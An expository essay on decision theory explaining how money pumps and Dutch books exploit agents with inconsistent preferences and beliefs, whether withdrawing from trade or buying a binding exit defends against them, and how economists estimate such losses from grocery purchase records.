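# Withdrawing from markets as a defence for agents with inconsistent preferences

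## What are inconsistent preferences, and how can a trader exploit them?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, anything that makes choices) ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. Most of the theory starts from the agent's preferences and puts a few conditions on them. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water. Preferences that break a standard condition like this are inconsistent, and according to an old argument, they cost the agent money. A trader can offer the agent a series of swaps, each of which it is glad to accept, that leave it with the same goods it started with but less cash. Philosophers call such a series a money pump.

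The agent could stop trading, or at least stop dealing with anyone clever enough to arrange the series of trades. How good this defence is depends on how the exploitation works and what the agent gives up by not trading.

### Cyclic preferences and the money pump

A preference ranks one thing against another, unlike notions such as "good" or "desired", which apply to a single item, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences. Strict preference and indifference are usually defined using the relation "at least as preferred as". An agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A is at least as preferred as B and B is not at least as preferred as A. If each is at least as preferred as the other, the agent is indifferent between them.

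The standard conditions on these rankings come from expected utility theory. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) derives the theory from four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. An agent who satisfies all four ranks uncertain prospects by the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Continuity is a technical condition, and debates about exploitation mostly concern the other three.

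The simplest way to break transitivity is to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson imagines someone choosing among cups of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers the sweeter cup. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, even though each comparison is sensible enough on its own. A flat-hunter who compares flats on rent, size and location, and always prefers the one that is better on two of the three, can also have cyclic preferences.

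Gustafsson's main example is a job negotiation in 1955. A dean has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because the higher rank is worth more than $500, and B to C for the same reason. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank. The candidate starts with contract A, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange.

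| Offer | Gives up | Receives | Why the candidate accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (full, $5,000) | C (assistant, $6,000) | $1,000 more pay | $20 |
| 2 | C (assistant, $6,000) | B (associate, $5,500) | higher rank for $500 | $40 |
| 3 | B (associate, $5,500) | A (full, $5,000) | higher rank for $500 | $60 |

The candidate now has the original offer again but is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to offer contract C again. If the candidate's preferences stay the same as the money runs down, eighty-three rounds will use up all but $20 of a year's salary.

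The story goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. In it, a Mr. S. pays a cynical department head $25 each time he swaps jobs. The bribes were secondary to their main complaint, that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally at all because whichever job he picks, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept for free, and traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

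A money pump works only if the agent will pay something to swap. Gustafsson explicitly assumes that if an agent strictly prefers X to Y, then there is some slightly worse version of X, called X⁻, that the agent still prefers to Y (X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y). The worsening can be as small as you like, and if the smallest coin is still too much, the trader can charge a small chance of losing the coin instead. An agent therefore can't escape by declaring that it never pays for anything. In Dougherty's version, from *A Deluxe Money Pump*, a customer makes three swaps with an ice-cream seller. Only the first costs money, and she names her own price for it, as long as it is above zero. She would lose the money even if the seller were a kindly old man who wanted everyone to have the flavour they like best.

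The candidate judges each offer as if it were the last, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. An agent who looks ahead can escape this particular series of offers, as Frederic Schick observed in 1986, though other series exploit agents with foresight too. The candidate also knows the whole set-up in advance. Gustafsson insists on this condition because people with consistent preferences also lose money to traders who know something they don't.

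### Other inconsistencies

Cycles are the most famous case, but a trader can also exploit other inconsistencies, such as violations of independence. Under independence, an agent that likes A at least as much as B should keep that ranking when each is mixed with the same chance of a third option C. Formally, for any probability p, the agent should like the lottery pA + (1−p)C at least as much as pB + (1−p)C.

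Now suppose someone would rather have a sure weekend in Paris than an 80 per cent chance of a fortnight in Rome, because Paris is certain. Offered raffle tickets instead, the same person would rather have a 20 per cent chance of Rome than a 25 per cent chance of Paris, because both are long shots and Rome is the bigger prize. Many people would find this reasonable. But the raffle is the first choice with a three-in-four chance of winning nothing added to both options (a quarter of 80 per cent is 20 per cent), so the person has reversed their preference in a way that independence forbids.

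Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Money pumping* gives a general recipe for exploiting such a flip, which fits this case well. The traveller holds the Paris ticket. Before the draw, the trader offers a binding contract to exchange the Paris weekend, if the ticket wins, for an 80 per cent chance of Rome. That turns a 25 per cent chance of Paris into a 20 per cent chance of Rome, which the traveller prefers and pays a small fee for. If the ticket loses, the traveller gets nothing and is out the fee. If it wins, the traveller holds an 80 per cent chance of Rome, but would rather have Paris for certain and pays a second fee to swap back. Either way, the traveller ends up with what the original ticket would have given, but less money. Armstrong calls this a weak money pump because the trader needs a fresh lottery each time, whereas a strong one, like the dean's, returns everybody to the starting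 position and can be repeated at once.

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Gustafsson's example is an apple and an orange. Adding a one-cent charge to the apple distinguishes this from indifference. An indifferent agent would now prefer the orange, while an agent who couldn't compare the two still can't. A trader can exploit this by offering the agent the orange for its apple, and then the apple with the charge for the orange. The agent ends up a cent worse off without ever having preferred to refuse a trade. But it never preferred to accept one either, so it may well stop at the orange, leaving the trader with no profit. Gustafsson calls this kind of money pump non-forcing and regards it as a poor way to make money.

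Finally, preferences can reverse over time. Suppose a worker is scheduled for the late shift on Friday. On Monday she would rather have the early shift and a free evening, so she pays a colleague $5 to swap. At dawn on Friday she would much rather stay in bed, so she pays $5 to swap back. She ends up with her original shift and $10 less. Davidson and colleagues proposed counting the same option at two different times as two different options. This removes the formal contradiction, but she has still lost the $10. In practice, it matters more whether she expects the reversal. A self-aware agent predicts on Monday how she will feel on Friday and would probably skip the first swap, while a naive agent believes every Monday that she will still want the early shift when Friday comes.

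### The Dutch book

Inconsistent beliefs can be exploited in the same way. Suppose an agent's confidence in a claim sets the price at which it will buy or sell a bet on that claim. If it is 40 per cent confident, it values a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true at 40 cents. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together guarantee it a loss.

Imagine a horse race with several runners and only one winner. An agent prices a bet that pays $1 on Red at 40 cents and the same bet on Blue at 40 cents, but prices the bet on "Red or Blue" at only 70 cents. The last price should be 80 cents, so a bookmaker sells the agent the two single bets and buys the combined one from it.

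| Result | Bet on Red (bought at 40¢) | Bet on Blue (bought at 40¢) | "Red or Blue" (sold at 70¢) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wins | +60¢ | −40¢ | −30¢ | −10¢ |
| Blue wins | −40¢ | +60¢ | −30¢ | −10¢ |
| Another horse wins | −40¢ | −40¢ | +70¢ | −10¢ |

The general payoff table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows that the loss always equals the gap between the combined price and the sum of the single prices. If the agent had priced the combined bet above 80 cents, the bookmaker would have reversed the direction of all three bets. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, thinks people too often leave out the converse result, that no such set of bets exists against prices that obey the laws of probability. Without that result, the threat of loss would give no reason to obey those laws, since agents who obey them might be equally exposed.

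A money pump exploits an agent's preferences through a sequence of trades that the agent must accept one after another, whereas the horse-race book exploits the agent's beliefs, and the bookmaker can place all three bets in the same minute. That leaves the agent very little time to spot the pattern and leave. It would have to add up the three prices before agreeing to any of the bets, and an agent that did that could just as well correct the prices. Some Dutch books do require a sequence, however. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes one with three wagers and a certain loss of two cents, where the bettor cannot make the third wager at the same time as the other two. Economists also use the term more broadly. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in *Safety in Markets*, use "Dutch book" for any sequence of trades that leaves a market participant strictly worse off, which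 covers the worker with her shifts.

### Withdrawing from trade

An agent suffers these losses only if it agrees to the trades, so it could refuse them. Dougherty calls the best-known version of this the foresight response. The ice-cream customer sees that the series of swaps would leave her with her original pint and no money, so she refuses the first one. Hájek makes a similar point about bets. Most people rightly believe that no scheming bookmakers live nearby, and someone who does meet one can turn down every bet. For Hájek, this is a reason not to take the Dutch book argument too literally as a warning about money. Gustafsson holds that the rarity of exploiters is irrelevant to whether openness to exploitation shows that an agent is irrational, but it does matter to an agent deciding whether to enter a market.

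The bluntest form of the defence is total withdrawal, meaning no trade with anybody. The candidate takes contract A and never negotiates again.

A milder version is to trade until the pattern shows and then quit, but this avoids a loss only if the candidate notices the pattern before the second swap. After one swap, the candidate holds C and has paid $20, and prefers that to the starting point, so stopping there does no harm. After two swaps, the candidate has paid $40 and holds B, despite preferring A to B and having had A for nothing. Refusing the third offer leaves the candidate with that loss, while accepting it gets A back at a total cost of $60. Most people would need at least one full cycle to notice the pattern.

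Selective withdrawal means avoiding only some counterparties, products or markets. The most appealing version is to avoid sophisticated traders, who understand the agent's preferences well enough to design offers around them. The candidate would refuse to haggle with the dean but still buy groceries. This keeps most of the benefits of trade, but it works only if the danger comes from clever people. Hájek notes that a bookmaker who is a "bumbling idiot", and who knows nothing about the agent's prices, could still sell it a losing set of bets by accident.

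Ways of withdrawing also differ in whether the agent can reverse them. A refusal is normally revocable. The ice-cream customer can say no, and a minute later the seller can make the same offer again to a customer whose preferences have not changed. Dougherty discusses a case of this sort, due to Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which one refusal does not secure the original pint, because the customer may accept a later offer. A binding exit is a withdrawal that the agent cannot reverse, for instance if the candidate signs contract A on terms that rule out any change of post. The difference matters only when another offer arrives, and an agent with inconsistent preferences has more reason than most to worry about what it will do then.

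Withdrawal in any of these forms is worthwhile only if it prevents the loss and the agent gives up less by withdrawing than it would have lost. The second condition is easy to forget because refusing a trade involves no payment. But exchange normally benefits both sides, so an agent that stays away forfeits its share of the gains. Suppose another university would give the candidate a post worth $500 more to them than any of the dean's three. Swearing off all negotiation would be a bad bargain if it saved the candidate from only one $60 lap, but a good one if the dean would really have gone round eighty-three times.

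## Does refusing to trade stop a money pump?

The candidate in the dean's office loses $60 by treating each swap as a separate deal. Frederic Schick, in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), objected that nobody has to trade this way, because a deal's value can depend on earlier deals. A dinner guest might want any one of three desserts but not all three. This is easiest to see when bets are offered together. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, grants that an agent can think each bet in a Dutch book is fair, add up the payoffs, see that the set guarantees a loss, and refuse it.

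Schick made the same point about deals offered one after another, writing that an agent "need not act as if he wore blinders". The agent may prefer A to B in general and still refuse to pay for A after noticing that they had it for free an hour ago.

By the time the pattern shows, though, the candidate holds B, and getting A back costs another $20. Gustafsson regards the chance of a free A as a sunk cost by then, and thinks it irrational to turn down the option you prefer because of how you got there. Schick argues that the options are no longer the same. Buying back a contract you once had for free is different from simply getting it, so the candidate can rank the buy-back below B. Gustafsson replies that if agents could divide up options as finely as they liked, any series of choices would count as consistent. That is a fair objection to using Schick's argument to defend cyclic preferences,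 but it has less force against a candidate who simply hates being exploited and walks out. Even if walking out is irrational, it prevents a third payment to the dean.

The candidate also has to notice the pattern. This is easy when one dean offers all three contracts, but the same swaps could come from three employers over ten years, with a recruiter's fee each time. Each move would look like an ordinary career step. The employers wouldn't have to conspire, and breaking off talks with one wouldn't prevent a swap with the next. The candidate could keep a running total of fees instead of judging each move separately, but the total would be hard to interpret, since people sometimes return to an old job for good reasons.

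### Looking ahead

The candidate would do better to see the series coming. Suppose the dean announces all his offers in advance. He will swap A for C at no charge, then C for B at no charge, then B for A at a price of $20. If the candidate refuses any offer, the dean leaves. Charging for only one swap simplifies the arithmetic without affecting the argument.

The candidate can now use backward induction, which means predicting their later choices and taking them into account in earlier ones. Starting with the last offer, they predict that if they held B, they would pay $20 to swap it for A. Swapping C for B at the second offer would therefore leave them with A and $20 poorer, and they would rather keep C. So if they swap A for C at the first offer, they will end up with C, which they prefer to A, and they accept.

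The candidate therefore takes the first swap, refuses the second and becomes an assistant professor on $6,000, having paid nothing. In Rabinowicz's version, every swap costs money, and the agent pays one fee to get something it prefers to what it had.

So foresight doesn't require total withdrawal. A candidate who refused to deal with the dean at all would have kept A, which they like less than C. Rabinowicz shows that this holds however many options the cycle contains and however many laps the trader has planned. The agent correctly predicts where accepting a swap will lead, and it could refuse and keep what it started with, so it accepts only if it prefers the final result and always stops before completing the first lap.

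Making a plan doesn't protect an agent, however, unless the agent accurately predicts what it will do next. Gustafsson considers an agent that picks an acceptable final result from all the possible ones and heads for it, without asking whether it will stop there. Suppose the candidate sets out for B. They rule out paying for A, because keeping A for free is better. They make two swaps and arrive at B as planned. But they can no longer get A for free, so their reason for not paying no longer applies, and they hand over the $20.

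### A trader who asks again

The dean's weakness is that he leaves when the candidate says no. Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a pump that works on agents with foresight. The only change it needs is a trader who keeps making offers after a refusal.

Suppose the dean announces that there will be exactly three meetings. At each one, he offers the next contract in the cycle in exchange for the one the candidate holds: C for A, B for C, or A for B plus $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean repeats the offer at the next meeting. The table starts with the last meeting because the candidate has to work out those choices first.

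| Meeting | Contract held | Final result of accepting | Final result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | B | A, $20 poorer | B | Accept |
| Third | C | B | C | Accept |
| Third | A | C | A | Accept |
| Second | C (accepted the first offer) | A, $20 poorer | B | Accept |
| Second | A (refused the first offer) | B | C | Accept |
| First | A | A, $20 poorer | B | Accept |

The candidate knows from the first meeting that accepting will lead them round the cycle and back to contract A with $20 less. They accept anyway because refusing would leave them with B, and they prefer A with $20 less to B.

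The candidate could still withdraw completely by refusing all three offers, and would then keep contract A and all their money. But they know they wouldn't refuse the third. After two refusals, they would still have A and be offered C, which they prefer, with no later meetings to consider.

Rabinowicz proves that the result is general. Suppose the agent will accept all *m* offers that remain after the current one. If it accepts the current offer too, it will move *m* + 1 steps round the cycle instead of *m*. The extra step always takes it to something it prefers, so it accepts. It also accepts at the last stage, where it has no later choices to predict, and so it accepts at every earlier stage. The proof assumes that the fee is too small to reverse a preference, however many fees the agent has already paid.

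A persistent bookmaker can exploit a bettor too. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that by tomorrow someone will have talked her into undue scepticism about some claim, leaving her only 50 per cent confident of it. Today she thinks that, if this happens, the claim will still be 75 per cent likely to be true. A bookmaker offers her two bets today. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if she turns sceptical. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if she doesn't turn sceptical. If she does turn sceptical, he will offer tomorrow to buy the second bet back for $10. Each price is fair by her estimates at the time. If she doesn't turn sceptical, she loses the $1 she paid for the first bet. If she does, she makes $4 on the first bet and loses $5 by selling the second back, so she again loses $1.

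She could refuse today's bets if that would make the bookmaker go away. But suppose he will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today. She knows her sceptical self would accept it, so refusing today's bets won't prevent the loss. If he adds a few cents in her favour to each bet, she takes all of them.

Rabinowicz doesn't think this makes her irrational, since she may have excellent reasons to distrust her future judgement. He compares an agent over time to a married couple with a joint account. The wife prefers *y* to *x* and *x* to *z*, while her husband prefers *z* to *y*. A trader swaps the wife's *x* for *y*, the husband's *y* for *z*, and the wife's *z* for *x*, charging each time. Neither has cyclic preferences, and both may know exactly what is going on. The wife can refuse her own trades but not her husband's. An agent that swears off trading is in much the same position, because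 it can't refuse trades on behalf of its future self.

### Predicting your own mistakes

The persistent trader's success depends on backward induction, which many philosophers distrust. To decide about the first swap, the candidate has to predict what they would do after refusing it. But if accepting is rational, refusing is a mistake, so they have to predict the behaviour of someone who has already made a mistake. It is unclear why they should assume that this person would choose sensibly from then on.

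Gustafsson shows how such doubts can stop the pump. Suppose the candidate expects that if they accepted C and then refused B at the second meeting, they would stubbornly keep C at the third, despite preferring B. Their choice at the second meeting would then be between ending up with C and paying for A, and they would keep C. Accepting at the first meeting therefore leads to C. If refusing at the first meeting still leads to B, they should refuse, because they prefer B to C. They end up with B and pay nothing. They expect to be stubborn only after an irrational first move, so a candidate who had always behaved rationally could still expect this.

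Rabinowicz responds to such worries by arguing that a short series gives the agent little evidence against its own rationality. If it starts out confident that it is rational, it can treat one or two slips as isolated. Dougherty objects that not every agent is so confident, and that two irrational refusals in a row would be quite a coincidence for a basically rational agent.

Dougherty also accuses Rabinowicz of wrongly claiming that only the last choice in the persistent trader's series can come after a mistake. This looks like a misreading, because Rabinowicz makes the claim about the standard pump, where it is true, before he introduces the persistent trader. But the worry about backward induction does apply to the persistent trader, and Rabinowicz later agreed that it needed a better answer.

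### Paying at once

That answer came twenty years later. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) reverse the order of the offers and let the trader leave when the agent accepts. They call this version the Upfront Money Pump.

Suppose the candidate in the dean's office has contract A. The dean first asks for $20 to leave things as they are. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B at no charge. If the candidate refuses that too, the dean offers to swap A for C. The dean leaves as soon as the candidate pays or accepts a swap, and he leaves after the third offer whatever the answer is.

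The first offer looks absurd, since the dean is asking for money and giving nothing in return. But the candidate works backwards:

- At the last offer they would swap A for C, because they prefer C.
- At the middle offer, refusing B therefore means ending up with C. They prefer B to C, so they would take B.
- At the first offer, refusing to pay therefore means ending up with B. They prefer A to B even at a cost of $20, so they pay.

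Keeping A for free would take three refusals. The candidate pays because they can see that they would manage only one.

Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the dealings, so the candidate never has to assume that they will choose rationally after making a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show this with a proof by contradiction. Suppose that refusing to pay the $20 is rational. Then a candidate who reaches the middle offer has done nothing irrational and has no reason to doubt that they will choose rationally later. Suppose that refusing B is also rational. Then they would reach the last offer without having made a mistake, and would take C. But they prefer B to C, so refusing B can't be rational. A rational candidate would therefore take B at the middle offer. Refusing to pay the $20 then leads to B, which they like less than A at $20, so refusing to pay isn't rational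 either.

The proof assumes only that a rational agent that has made no mistakes so far will stay rational and expects to. This assumption is much weaker than the one behind the persistent trader's pump, and most people would accept it. Rabinowicz had believed until then that no such pump was possible. In 2001 he had found a similar series in which an agent with cyclic preferences misses out on a sure gain, but he thought that taking money from the agent would require the more questionable form of backward induction. In the upfront version, the agent pays money instead of missing out on a gain.

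Someone might object that the candidate does nothing wrong by paying, because they can't make their later self refuse B and C and so can't really get A for free. Gustafsson agrees that the payment seems rational given the candidate's preferences, and blames the preferences. A candidate deciding whether to withdraw therefore can't avoid the loss by thinking harder about the offers, since carelessness doesn't cause it.

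The sum can be as large as the dean likes. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz build a ruinous version for an agent that will always pay one cent more to move to the option it prefers, no matter how much the options already cost. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for $1,000,000.02. If they refuse, he offers B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A again for $999,999.99, and so on down to C for one cent. At the last offer, the candidate would pay a cent for C. One offer earlier, they would pay two cents for B, because the alternative is C for a cent, and one offer before that, they would pay three cents for A. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer, so at the first one the candidate pays $1,000,000.02 to keep a contract they already have.

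The list contains more than a hundred million offers, and the dean makes only one of them. At one offer a second, the rest would take him over three years. The candidate pays only if they believe that he would make the remaining offers. This doesn't affect the argument about rationality, since Gustafsson and Rabinowicz stipulate that the agent knows what the trader will do. But it suggests that, in practice, an agent should be quicker to call a trader's bluff when the threat is a hundred million offers than when it is three.

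### Trades worth taking whatever happens next

Dougherty wanted a money pump that didn't rely on backward induction. In his example, the ice-cream customer starts with one pint of each flavour. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however many pints she has. The seller will offer her strawberry for vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. He will make each offer whether or not she accepts the others.

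She doesn't need to predict anything. Whatever she does about the other two offers, accepting the first means giving up a pint of vanilla and a little money for a pint of strawberry, and she prefers the strawberry. The same goes for trading strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If she makes all three trades, she has one pint of each flavour again and has lost the money she paid.

Foresight doesn't help her. Suppose she knows that she will accept the second and third trades. If she refuses the first, she will end up with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. If she accepts it, she will end up with one pint of each flavour but will have paid the fee. She can see that accepting means a certain loss compared with what she has now, but she still prefers it to refusing, because it gives her strawberry instead of a second pint of vanilla.

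The pump Dougherty calls deluxe works on fewer agents than the upfront one. He admits that it doesn't work on someone whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but become consistent once there are two in the freezer. It also doesn't work for things that people can't have at the same time. A candidate who can have only one job can't own one contract of each kind and trade them separately.

Dougherty's argument also requires that the customer's choices not influence one another. Suppose that accepting the first trade would lead her to accept the others, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them. She would then be choosing between paying the fee to end up with her three pints and keeping them without paying, so she would refuse. Dougherty mentions this as a limit on his argument, but it also shows that withdrawal succeeds only if the first refusal leads to the later ones.

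### What is a binding exit worth?

A binding exit does this, because an agent that has used one can't accept later offers. Gustafsson discusses such an exit as an extra option that may come with a cost, but neither he nor Rabinowicz works out what an agent would pay for it. The calculation that follows extends their work by adding one branch to their upfront pump, and they don't claim its results.

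For the first $20, the dean agrees to stop making offers, so he is already selling a way to withdraw from trading. The candidate buys it because nobody else sells one. Suppose that before the dean's first offer, the candidate can sign contract A with a free clause that rules out any change of post. They can keep A for free by signing, keep A but lose $20 by paying the dean, or end up with B by refusing both. They prefer the first result to each of the others, so they sign. Their cyclic preferences don't interfere, because the only contract they prefer to A is C, and they know they would take B before C was offered.

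The same clause would stop the persistent dean, whose first offer is also effectively a choice between B and paying for A. It would protect the ice-cream customer too, as long as it covered all three trades and she correctly predicted that she would accept them. In the standard pump, though, the candidate would decline a free exit because they expect to get C without paying and would give that up by signing.

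The candidate has to exit early. Suppose they can exit, by signing, only once B has been offered. Signing gets them A, accepting gets them B, and refusing gets them C at the next offer. They prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever they choose, they would rather have one of the other options. By the time the dean offers C, they no longer want to sign, because they prefer C to A.

Now suppose the exit costs *c*, and the candidate would pay at most *m* to have A instead of B. If the dean knows both figures, he will ask for slightly less than the smaller one. If he asks for more than *c*, the candidate uses the exit, provided they would rather pay *c* than end up with B. If he asks for more than *m*, they refuse and take B when he offers it. The table assumes that *m* is $100.

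| Cost of exit | The dean's best price | What the candidate does | Candidate's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit available | Just under $100 | Pays the dean | Just under $100 |
| Free | No price works | Signs | Nothing |
| $30 | Just under $30 | Pays the dean | Just under $30 |
| $150 | Just under $100 | Pays the dean | Just under $100 |

In the third row the candidate never uses the exit, but it saves them about $70 by limiting what the dean can charge. If he asked for $60, they would sign and pay the $30 elsewhere. In the last row the exit is useless, because they would rather have B than pay $150 to avoid it.

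An exit that costs two cents isn't worth buying when the dean wants only one cent. An exit is worth far more in the ruinous version, where refusing the first offer leads to B at a price of $1,000,000.01. The candidate would then willingly pay $30, or even $30,000, for the exit.

Gustafsson replies that adding an option to withdraw changes the problem. In the original problem, the agent can pay or refuse at the first offer and can still accept the later ones. A choice that removes those later opportunities is an additional option. He compares this to Odysseus, who can sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or untied, but has only the second option if he has no rope. If someone insists on including the exit, Gustafsson attaches a penalty to it that is large enough to make the agent prefer the other options, and the original pump works again.

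The calculation above shows that this cost only has to exceed the trader's price, which may be close to zero. Gustafsson is therefore right that the mere possibility of an exit doesn't rescue cyclic preferences. He holds that rational preferences mustn't lead to exploitation in any possible situation, and in some possible situations every exit costs too much.

Gustafsson thinks that an agent who decides to refuse all offers can still accept them, so merely deciding may not give the candidate the same protection. Rabinowicz similarly distinguishes adopting a plan, which the agent has to carry out with a fresh decision at each step, from making a single choice that settles everything. Only the single choice adds a branch to the decision tree. Some philosophers believe that a rational agent can stick to its plans without being bound to them, or follow a rule that keeps it from being money-pumped,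 but that is a claim about how agents should choose, and it needs a separate argument.

An agent that already has cyclic preferences faces only some of the possible situations, so it needs to know which ways to withdraw exist where it trades. Some do exist, such as schemes that let gamblers bar themselves from casinos. It also matters who sets the price of withdrawing. If the dean draws up the contract with the no-change clause, he can charge whatever he likes for it, and the candidate is again paying to be left alone.

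## How much can be taken from an inconsistent agent who stays in the market?

The dean's $60 is fictional, so it doesn't show how much real people lose by staying in the market. Economists have tried to estimate these losses from shopping records, which list the prices people faced and what they bought.

### Putting a price on a cycle of purchases

Suppose a shopper buys coffee and tea every month. In January coffee costs $2 a packet and tea $1, and she buys two packets of coffee and one of tea. In February coffee costs $1 and tea $2, and she buys one packet of coffee and two of tea.

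| | January's basket (2 coffee, 1 tea) | February's basket (1 coffee, 2 tea) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at January's prices | $5 (bought) | $4 |
| Cost at February's prices | $4 | $5 (bought) |

In January she turns down February's basket, which is a dollar cheaper, so she seems to prefer January's. In February she turns down January's basket, which is now cheaper, so she seems to prefer February's. Economists call a preference inferred in this way a revealed preference. Her purchases violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which rules out cycles like this one.

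Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how serious a violation is by how much an arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences, could make from it. He buys each basket in the month when it is cheap and sells it to her in the month when she wants it. (He needs one of January's baskets in stock at the start, and has one again at the end.) Each of the two baskets costs him $4 and she pays $5 for it, so he makes $2 on her spending of $10, which gives this cycle a money pump index of 20 per cent.

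In symbols, let p¹ and p² be the two months' prices, x¹ and x² the baskets she bought, and p·x the cost of basket x at prices p. Then

MPI = [p¹·(x¹ − x²) + p²·(x² − x¹)] / [p¹·x¹ + p²·x²] = (1 + 1) / (5 + 5) = 0.2

A longer cycle adds one term to the top and one to the bottom for each extra purchase.

Unlike the candidate in the dean's office, this shopper gains nothing by refusing to deal with the arbitrageur, because he charges her the same $10 she would spend at the shop. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) use the same numbers in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* and note that she could have had the same two baskets for $8 by buying each in the other month. She wastes $2 even without the arbitrageur, and if she deals with him, he collects it.

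In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) describes a version closer to the dean's, in which the arbitrageur sells upgrades. In January the shopper paid a dollar extra to have that month's basket instead of the other. If she already owned the other one, she should therefore pay at least a dollar to swap. In February she should pay at least a dollar to swap back. She would end up with her original basket and $2 less. Here, refusing to trade would save her the money. But nobody in the shopping data made swaps like these, so the loss is inferred from ordinary purchases.

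### Two years of groceries

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the checkout records of 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They looked at fourteen product categories, nearly all food. They grouped purchases into 26 four-week periods to reduce the effect of households stocking up one week and buying nothing the next.

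Of the 494 households, 396 broke the axiom at least once. The typical index was about 6 per cent, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213, and only a few households had an index above 10 per cent. The researchers checked only cycles of up to four purchases, because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles. Kader later used random sampling to estimate the average over cycles of every length, and also got 6.1 per cent. Each household's worst cycle averaged 9.4 per cent, and the highest for any household was 40 per cent.

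Violations are rare, so a household would not lose $12.80 every month. The 26 periods form 325 pairs, and the households that broke the axiom did so in about three pairs on average. Suppose a household has three violating pairs that share no months, each with an index of 6 per cent. Each pair covers two months' spending, or $426, so an arbitrageur could make about $26 from each and $77 altogether. That is 1.4 per cent of the roughly $5,500 the household would have spent on food over the two years.

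Echenique and colleagues found a higher index among poorer and smaller households. They also report a higher index for older and less educated households, but those differences aren't statistically significant at the usual level in their regressions.

### The arbitrageur's best plan

An average over cycles is an odd guide to what an arbitrageur could take, since he wouldn't bother with the less profitable cycles. Lanier and colleagues instead work out the most he could make from the whole record, which they call the total money pump. He has to buy every basket that the shopper bought, but he can choose which period to buy each one in. If σ is a reshuffling of the baskets among the periods, his best profit is

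TMP = max over σ of Σ pᵗ·(xᵗ − x^σ(t))

This is a problem in optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that matches supplies to destinations at the lowest total cost.

In one example, a shopper buys a different item in each of four periods and pays $4 each time. The worst single violation is between the first and fourth purchases, where exchanging their timing would save $5. But an arbitrageur earns more by exchanging the first with the second and the third with the fourth, which saves $4 per exchange and yields $8 on spending of $16. In another example, a small change in one purchase removes two of the shopper's four violations. The total money pump stays at $2, but the average profit per violation rises from $1.50 to $2 because the two violations removed were the small ones.

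The new measure's main addition is a link to waste. Lanier and colleagues assume that the shopper has stable tastes and that her satisfaction adds up from one period to the next. They choose the tastes that make her purchases look least wasteful, and work out how much less she could have spent for the same satisfaction. They prove that this figure always equals the arbitrageur's maximum profit. The total money pump therefore measures her overspending whether or not an arbitrageur exists.

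The total can also be positive for someone whose purchases are consistent. Suppose a family buys one unit each of two festive goods in November, at $1 apiece, and two of each in December, at $2 apiece. An arbitrageur who bought the large basket in November and the small one in December would spend $4 each month. He would collect what the family spends, which is $2 in November and $8 in December, and so make $2 overall. But the family just wants more at the holidays, and its purchases satisfy the axiom. Lanier and colleagues therefore define a second version in which the arbitrageur may not lose money in any period. This rules out the plan above, which loses $2 in November. The restricted total is zero exactly when the purchases satisfy the axiom.

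The arbitrageur can find his best plan quickly with a computer, using linear programming, so the amount of calculation involved doesn't protect the shopper. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, show that the average index is computationally hard to work out for large sets of data, but the arbitrageur doesn't need the average. He also doesn't need to predict the shopper's next purchase if he trades with her for long enough. Lanier and colleagues find that the best long-run plan depends only on how often each set of prices and each basket comes up.

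His costs are a bigger obstacle. All these figures are upper bounds, because they assume that he knows the shopper's habits and pays nothing to store or deliver the goods, which include perishables such as eggs and ice cream. He would also have to undercut the shop slightly, since she has no reason to switch to him at the same price. And she would have to keep shopping the same way, whereas some subjects change their choices when experimenters pump them repeatedly. Few people would go to this trouble for $77 over two years, and Echenique and colleagues call the arbitrageur a fictional character. But the bound applies only to someone who resells goods at the recorded prices, so a trader like the dean, who invents his own offers and can repeat them, might take much more.

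### Are the shoppers really inconsistent?

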